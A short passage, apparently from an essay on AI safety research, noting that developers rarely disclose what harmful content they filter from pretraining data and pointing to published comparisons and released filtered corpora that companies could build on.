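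Outsiders would see none of this unless a company published it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none has said precisely what it removed or how it judged the result. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic have since published a comparison for weapons knowledge. A company that wanted to publish a similar comparison for dispositions could start from the filtered corpora, documents and test questions that Tice and colleagues have released.
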